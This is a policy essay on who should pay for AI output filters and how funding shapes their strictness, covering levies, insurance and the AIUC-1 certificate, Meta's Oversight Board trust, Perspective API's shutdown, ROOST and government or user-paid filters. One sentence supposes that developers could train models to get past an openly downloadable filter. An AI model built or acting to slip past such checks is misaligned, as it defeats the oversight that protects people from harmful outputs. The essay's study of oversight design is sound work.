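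Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who did not, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration. One explanation is that advisers feel freer to mislead someone they have warned. This was a laboratory experiment with small sums, so it may not predict how companies behave.

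The people who most need disclosed information, such as those shown in deepfakes, may be unable to use it. A deployer that learns who a vendor's largest customer is can choose another vendor, but it may prefer a lenient one.

Disclosing a customer's share of a vendor's income would have more effect if a large share triggered a review. For example, a rule could require a back-check of the filter's settings for any customer that provides more than 15% of the vendor's income. The customer could still threaten to leave, but the vendor would have a better reason to refuse its demands, because someone else would soon check the filter's threshold.

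## Funding arrangements that could protect a filter's independence

Disclosure and contract rules leave a vendor dependent on its customers for income. Another approach is to have someone else pay. In an appendix to their paper, Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to payment by the audited developer: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, businesses that use the models in high-stakes or regulated work, an industry levy, or some mixture. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

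Lakera and Alice already earn their money from businesses that use the models, though this arrangement would be a big change for auditors. It makes a filter vendor less dependent on developers and more dependent on deployers. The other options would be bigger changes. The evidence on free and charity-funded tools comes from software much like an output filter. The evidence on levies, insurers and trusts comes from auditing, certification and social media oversight, so applying it to filter vendors is an inference.

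The arrangements would typically divide control as follows:

| Source of money | Chooses the vendor | Sets the fee | Writes the policy | Can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Customer | Vendor and customer | Customer | Customer |
| Levy | The fund | The fund | The fund or the law | Legislature, or members if the levy is voluntary |
| Insurer | Customer, within the insurer's conditions | Vendor and customer | Customer, above the insurer's minimum | Customer or insurer |
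| Trust | Trustees | Trustees | An independent panel | Donor, but only for future gifts |
| Membership dues | Each member, by joining | The member-funded body | The body or the law | Members, one at a time |
| Charity | Deployer | Often free | Deployer | Donors |
| Government | Regulator | Regulator | Legislature or regulator | Government |
| User | User | Vendor | User | User |

The table leaves out who bears the losses from mistakes, because changing who pays the vendor often doesn't affect that. The image service in the earlier example preferred a 10% threshold to a 1% one because other people bore 90 of the 99 lost through each missed harm. If a fund pays the vendor but the service still sets the threshold, the service will still choose 10%.

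### A levy on AI companies

Under a pooled levy, companies above a certain size pay into a fund, and the fund pays the vendors. A company then can't punish a strict vendor by withholding its fee. Similarly, when a central pool paid auditors in Gujarat, the factories they audited couldn't withhold fees from strict auditors.

In the United States, listed companies and brokers pay a compulsory fee that supports the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of audit firms. The companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This kind of funding still depends on politics, though. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to another regulator, but the Senate dropped that provision.

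A fund could go further and assign each deployer a filter at random, but this would be much harder than assigning an auditor. Gujarat's auditors measured pollutants against legal limits at every plant, and a poor auditor didn't interrupt production. A filter runs inside the product and has to suit it. A medical service that was assigned a filter designed for children's games would withhold harmless answers from patients until the next assignment. Each reassignment would also discard the previous vendor's adjustments, and it might force a deployer to send its users' conversations to a firm that a competitor owns.

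The fund could instead let deployers keep their filters and pay for back-checks. Suppose 200 deployers earn $20 billion a year from AI products that produce 100 billion outputs. At $1.00 per 1,000 outputs, filtering everything costs $100 million, or 0.5% of their revenue. For back-checks, the fund runs a second vendor's filter on a random 1% of the outputs, which costs $1 million. If the two filters give different results for one in 1,000 of these outputs, people have to read a million outputs, which costs another $1 million at $1 each. The total of $2 million is 0.01% of revenue, or two cents per 1,000 outputs.

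The second filter helps the human readers find far more missed harms. Suppose one in 10,000 outputs is harmful and gets past the first filter, and the second filter catches 60% of these. The back-checks would then find about 60,000 missed harms, or 300 per deployer. If the fund instead spent the whole $2 million on having people read random outputs, the readers would find about 200, or one per deployer. The disputed outputs would also include harmless ones that the first filter had blocked, so the fund could estimate both kinds of mistake. It would still need some random reading to learn about harms that both filters miss.

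Assigning the second filter at random is easy, because users don't wait for its results and a poorly matched filter wouldn't block any output. The fund could change the filter every month. Deployers would reasonably object to giving private conversations to another company, so the second filter might have to run on the deployer's computers, with an outside examiner choosing which conversations it checks.

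Back-checks alone would reveal a lenient threshold but wouldn't make the payer want a stricter one. To change that, the fund could charge the payer for each missed harm it finds. In the example, the 1% sample and 60% detection rate give each missed harm a 0.6% chance of being found. The fund would therefore have to charge the image service 15,000 for each one found to make it bear the other 90 on average. The service's best threshold would then fall to 1%. The money should go to someone other than the fund, such as victims, because otherwise the fund would gain by calling doubtful outputs harmful.

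Companies that pay into a fund may also try to control it. A developer that provides 40% of a voluntary fund can threaten to leave, which puts the fund in the same position as a vendor with one large customer. A compulsory levy removes that threat, but the payers can still seek seats on the fund's board or lobby for a weaker policy. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, proposes an industry-supported public interest fund modeled on the funds that expanded internet access. This would end dependence on any single company, but the proposal doesn't settle who would run the fund.

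### Insurers and the AIUC-1 certificate

An insurer that pays claims over harmful outputs has a direct interest in whether the filter works. Brundage and colleagues think insurers would be good candidates to pay for audits because they profit from estimating risk accurately. An insurer can also see patterns across its customers. A deployer that faces one serious claim in 50 years learns little from its own experience, but an insurer with 500 such customers sees about ten claims a year.

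The clearest attempt to connect insurance with AI safety checks is AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The start-up launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Fortune (2025). *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas, including safety, security and privacy, backed by third-party audits. Applicants undergo technical testing and a review of their procedures. According to a promotional profile in the newsletter Why You Should Join, certified companies must renew every year and undergo new tests at least every quarter, and the audit affects the price of their insurance.

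AIUC-1 covers the whole agent, and an output filter would be only one way to meet some of its controls. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, obtained insurance through the certificate. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says in Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate addresses false answers, unauthorized actions, data leaks and security weaknesses. Those are the risks that worry businesses buying an agent, but controls against them might do little for a person depicted in a deepfake made with a certified product.

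Insurance can make a payer more lenient or leave its preferences unchanged, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the image service insures 7 of the 9 it loses from each missed harm, and the other 2 is bad publicity that it can't insure. If the premium is the same at every threshold, the service loses only 2 from each missed harm, and its best threshold rises from 10% to 33%. If the premium rises with the expected claims, the service bears the full 9, and its best threshold returns to 10%.

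Basing the premium on an audit can therefore cancel the leniency that insurance would otherwise encourage. It doesn't lower the threshold to 1%, because nobody can claim the other 90 in damage from the service or its insurer. Courts could lower the threshold by making the service liable for more of the damage, since an accurate premium would include that liability.

An insurer that chose the filter's threshold itself would want a very strict one. It pays for successful claims over missed harms and normally loses nothing when the filter withholds a harmless answer. Customers limit that strictness because they can switch insurers.

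An insurer has less reason to want a strict filter if its policy excludes a type of harm or caps the payout. With a cap of $10 million, the insurer loses no more from a $500 million disaster than from a $10 million one. A new insurer that wants customers quickly may also accept weak filters, because the claims might not arrive for years.

AIUC's income gives it reasons to be both careful and lenient. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the security company Mindgard, reports that AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies and doesn't carry the whole risk. Ordinary commission rewards selling more policies, which is easier if more companies pass. AIUC also earns contingent commission, which in insurance often depends on how profitable the policies turn out to be. If AIUC's does, certifying companies that later cause expensive claims would reduce its income.

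Critics quoted by Mindgard object that AIUC writes the standard, grants the certificates and arranges the insurance. Outside auditors provide some separation, but AIUC earns its commission only if a company passes the audit and buys the policy. Accountants may add another check, since Desai notes that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offer AIUC-1 alongside SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls.

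AIUC also has ties to developers and evaluators. Its investors include Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, and Kvist was an early Anthropic employee, according to Reinsurance News. Rajiv Dattani, another AIUC cofounder, sits on METR's board and is its former chief operating officer, as Bak-Coleman points out. Dattani and an AIUC colleague are among the more than 40 coauthors of the paper that recommends looking closely at insurers as payers. AIUC would probably gain business if governments accepted the argument for insurers, though the argument doesn't depend on who made it.

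### The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board

A company can give up control of money by paying it into a trust. Meta did this for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta announced contributions of $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022. According to the Oversight Board, Meta can't take the money back, and the trust can use it only to fund, manage and oversee the Board.

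The Board has used this protection to disagree with Meta. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) count more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to remove or restore content. They also count more than 300 recommendations, about 75% of which Meta adopted in whole or in part. The Board calculated the adoption rate itself, and Meta may find modest recommendations easier to adopt. In April 2025 the Board sharply criticized Meta for ending its American fact-checking programme and loosening its content rules.

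Meta originally chose many of the Board's members, but the Board now recruits its own. This makes it more organizationally independent than the moderation contractors were, and the client could also withhold all of the contractors' money.

The trust protects only what Meta has already paid in. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, planned further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop funding it after that. Staff expected more layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board, which can weaken an oversight body even if it still has money.

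The next month, Meta committed more money to keep the Board running through 2028 and renewed its promise to refer difficult cases, according to Board co-chair Carozza in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. Carozza didn't state the amount, but MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, citing Reuters, puts it at $13 million. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years, so the new sum would cover less than half a year at the old rate.

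The cuts came about a year after the Board's criticism, but Meta was also looking for savings to pay for AI infrastructure, and it cut other moderation spending at the same time. The timing alone can't show that Meta was punishing the Board. Still, a Board member who expects to need Meta's money after 2028 has a reason to consider how Meta will react to a ruling.

Other funders would help protect the Oversight Board's independence, but Meta has been the only contributor to its trust. The Board has tried to work with AI companies, which would require changes to its governing documents. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that Meta hadn't moved forward with those changes. Meta can't direct how the Board spends its existing money, but it still has influence over whether the Board can find another source.

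A trust able to cover its spending from investment returns would be safer. If it spent 4% of its assets each year, it would need $750 million to provide $30 million annually. Meta has contributed a little over $280 million to the existing trust, which has been spending the principal as well as the returns. The back-check program in the levy example costs far less, and a $50 million endowment could support it at the same 4% rate.

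The Board's work also costs too much per case to be a model for running a filter. The $280 million works out to about $1.4 million for each of 200 decisions, although it also paid for policy advice and the Board's other work. A trust could more realistically support a panel that writes a filter's policy, sets its minimum strictness and rules on a few disputed outputs. The deployer would keep paying for the filter itself, and the panel would need access to the filter's settings to check compliance with its rulings.

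### Membership dues

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity founded in 1996, gets much of its income from yearly fees that its members pay according to their size. Its analysts judge whether images of child sexual abuse are illegal under British law. Members use its lists of web addresses and digital fingerprints to block known material. The fingerprints can't match a new AI image, so these lists cover only part of what an output filter must catch.

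Suppose a charity's 200 members pay it £5 million a year in total, and the ten largest pay £150,000 each. The charity would lose 3% of that income if one of the ten left, and 30% if they all did. The large members compete, so they will rarely all object to the same decision about a particular image, but they could all object to something that raises their costs, such as a requirement to check private messages.

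The charity's members also can't ask for a looser definition of illegal images in return for their fees, because Parliament and the courts set that definition. Many output filters have to judge insults, medical advice or violent stories, and the law often has no clear rule for these. A member-funded body would have to write its own policy on them, and its members would want different things.

A filter that is independent of any one member can still make mistakes. In December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a member-funded British charity, added a Wikipedia page to its blocklist because the page showed the cover of a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions, with a photograph of a naked girl. Several large British internet providers blocked the page, which also disrupted editing for many Wikipedia users in Britain. The charity reversed its decision within a week, citing how long and how widely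 the image had been available. The block mostly affected Wikipedia's readers and editors, who had no vote as members. The episode provides little evidence about whether members influence the charity, but it shows why a member-funded filter needs a way for outsiders to appeal.

### Google's closure of Perspective API

Perspective API, a free tool that scores how "toxic" a piece of text is, shows what can happen when one company provides all the money. Google's Jigsaw unit launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Publishers including the New York Times used it to manage comments, and AI developers used it to clean training data and score their models' output.

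Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and Jigsaw's wish to work on new challenges. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Nothing in the notice suggests that Google disliked how strictly Perspective scored text. Perspective's funding apparently didn't depend on its strictness, so it was financially independent in that respect, but Google could still end it.

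Researchers had come to rely heavily on Perspective API. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the tool, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to run its model on new text or repeat those measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which will help with comparisons to past results.

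Google could also change the tool while it was in use. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the tool as slurs and coded language changed, but it didn't publish a full list of changes or let users stay on an old version. A deployer that kept the same threshold could have started blocking much less without knowing why.

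The tool also made uneven mistakes. In one comparison, it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw hadn't published who labeled the training data or what instructions they received, so outsiders could measure such differences but couldn't trace their cause. This problem had nothing to do with payment, and a filter with secure funding from a neutral source can still be hard to check.

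Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a successor to Perspective, including independence from what it evaluates and enough funders to survive the loss of any one. They argue that relying on OpenAI's free moderation service would again leave users dependent on one company, because OpenAI can change the model while keeping the name customers use for it. Google could have transferred Perspective to another organization, as Meta did in 2022 when it gave Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the non-profit MLCommons.

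Spreading the funding is hard in practice. A filter needs maintenance for as long as people use it because language keeps changing, but research grants usually end after a few years. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that there is no lasting way to pay for this maintenance, and they don't estimate its cost. Their criticism of Perspective also relies partly on Jigsaw's openness, since the company published more about the tool's faults than most vendors do about theirs.

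### ROOST and filters that deployers run themselves

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a non-profit that gives away safety software. It began in February 2025 with more than $27 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). Its founding partners include Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several foundations. Partners agreed to use the tools and contribute code, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*.

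ROOST does not get everything from one founder, as Perspective did from Google. But its corporate backers come from the industry its tools are meant to check, since OpenAI and Google are developers and Discord and Roblox are deployers. Bak-Coleman doubts that passing AI money through a charity before it reaches an evaluator removes the influence, and suggests using the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the result materially less. That outsider might worry less about software that anyone can inspect and run than about a report based on secret evidence. The founders could still influence which tools ROOST builds first and which it never builds.

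ROOST has saved one commercial product from disappearing. In July 2025 it bought the technology of Cove, a start-up whose moderation service had customers such as Notion. Cove's software needed the company's engineers to run it, so ROOST spent several months rebuilding it so that others could run it. ROOST released the rebuilt software as Coop in February 2026, according to its *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). Sentropy's business customers had no such successor product when Discord bought the company and closed its products.

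ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes a small messaging platform that runs the safety software Coop for $260 a month, 60% less than the alternatives. In its first two weeks with Coop, the platform reportedly found 19 threats to children that it would otherwise have missed. This is ROOST's own account of a satisfied user, but it shows that even a small company can run its own safety software.

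Coop organizes content review, but much of the detection comes from other companies' tools. It connects to free detectors from Google and OpenAI and to Meta's system for matching known images. In November 2026, OpenAI added a detector for child sexual abuse material, free to applicants it approves. OpenAI requires applicants to have a way to review and report what the detector finds, which is reasonable for such material, but OpenAI still decides who gets access. A deployer running Coop on its own computers could therefore lose part of its detection if one of these companies withdrew a service.

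A filter that runs entirely on the deployer's computers, such as Llama Guard, avoids this. Another is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released openly with ROOST in October 2025. The deployer can test the exact version it uses, which Perspective's users couldn't do, but it has to pay for computers and engineers and update the filter as people find new ways around it.

Running its own copy of the filter doesn't make a deployer any stricter. In the image service example, the service would still choose a 10% threshold, with no vendor to object. Hartmann and colleagues point out that when a filter reads its policy from written instructions, as Llama Guard can, the user of the filter writes the definition of harm and usually keeps no better record of changes to it than Google kept of changes to Perspective.

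Open filters therefore protect better against developers and vendors than against deployers. They could also make back-checks cheaper. A levy-funded examiner could run the same open filter on samples from every deployer at a fixed threshold and publish comparable results. Developers could train their models to get past a filter they can download, so the examiner would also need some private tests.

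### Filters that a government requires or pays for

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, override a service's choice of detection technology by ordering it to use accredited technology to find terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, accredits the technology, and the government approves the minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom must obtain an expert report on the service before it issues an order. It began consulting on the accuracy standards in December 2024, and it needs approved standards before it can accredit any technology.

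The power applies to services where users share content with each other or search for it, so it wouldn't reach every chatbot's output filter. Under a similar rule for AI, the deployer would still pay the vendor but would have less say in choosing it. The vendor would have to satisfy both the accrediting body and the deployer. If several products were accredited, deployers could pick the most lenient, so the minimum standard would matter more than the list of approved vendors. That standard would also need to limit wrongful blocks, as China's does.

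A government could pay for the filter instead. The vendor would then no longer depend on companies that lose money when the filter blocks an answer, but it would depend on a government, which has its own interests in what people read. Officials in Gabon suspended Facebook and TikTok over "false information", among other complaints, and Indonesia and Malaysia banned the chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexualized deepfakes. The Grok bans responded to a serious harm, but Just Security questions whether banning a whole platform is proportionate.

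Governments also press for fewer refusals, as the US purchasing agency did in its draft clause against them. One administration could demand that a vendor with a yearly public contract block more, and the next could demand that it block less. The vendor would have little protection if the same minister both defined the forbidden content and decided whether to renew the contract.

Parliament or Congress could reduce this risk by limiting a public filter to content that is already illegal, fixing its budget for longer than one term, and letting people challenge its decisions in court. The vendor could also publish its thresholds and block rates so that sudden changes would be visible. Even with these safeguards, a government has less power to misuse if it pays only for back-checks, because it can publish an unfair score for a filter but can't make that filter withhold an answer.

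### Filters that users choose and pay for

Users could also choose their own filter and take it from one chatbot to another. At $1.00 per 1,000 answers, the filter would cost about 60 cents a month for someone who asks for 20 answers a day. The social network Bluesky already offers something similar for posts, letting users subscribe to outside labeling services and choose which labeled content to hide.

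Users are good judges of how strict a filter should be when they bear the consequences of both kinds of mistake. A person who asks about a medicine loses useful information if the filter blocks a harmless answer, and may get hurt if it lets bad advice through. The users of the health chatbot in the earlier example would have chosen a more lenient filter than the payer did. A user-paid vendor would also have millions of small customers, so losing any one of them would barely affect its revenue.

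Users who pay for a filter would still notice wrongful blocks more easily than missed harms, as deployers do. Someone who receives confident but dangerous medical advice may never learn that a stricter filter would have stopped it. Public test results would help users judge what a filter misses, but they would do less for a person in a mental health crisis, who may switch off the filter when they most need it, or for a child whose parent pays for it. A parent may block far more than a teenager needs, including information about sexuality or abuse at home.

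The developer or deployer would also have to cooperate. If a filter runs on the user's device, the company needs to let it see each answer before the user does. Otherwise the filter has to run on the company's computers, where the company could refuse to support a vendor that made its product look unsafe.

A filter that the user chooses doesn't protect other people from that user. A teenager who wants a nude deepfake of a classmate will pick a filter that allows it, or none. The same applies to people who want help writing malware, imitating a relative's voice for a fraud, or faking a recording of a candidate before an election. The user benefits from a lenient filter while someone else suffers the harm, so the user's best threshold is even higher than the payer's 10% in the image service example. Paying for a filter wouldn't protect the classmate either, because it would have to cover every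 image generator anyone might use.
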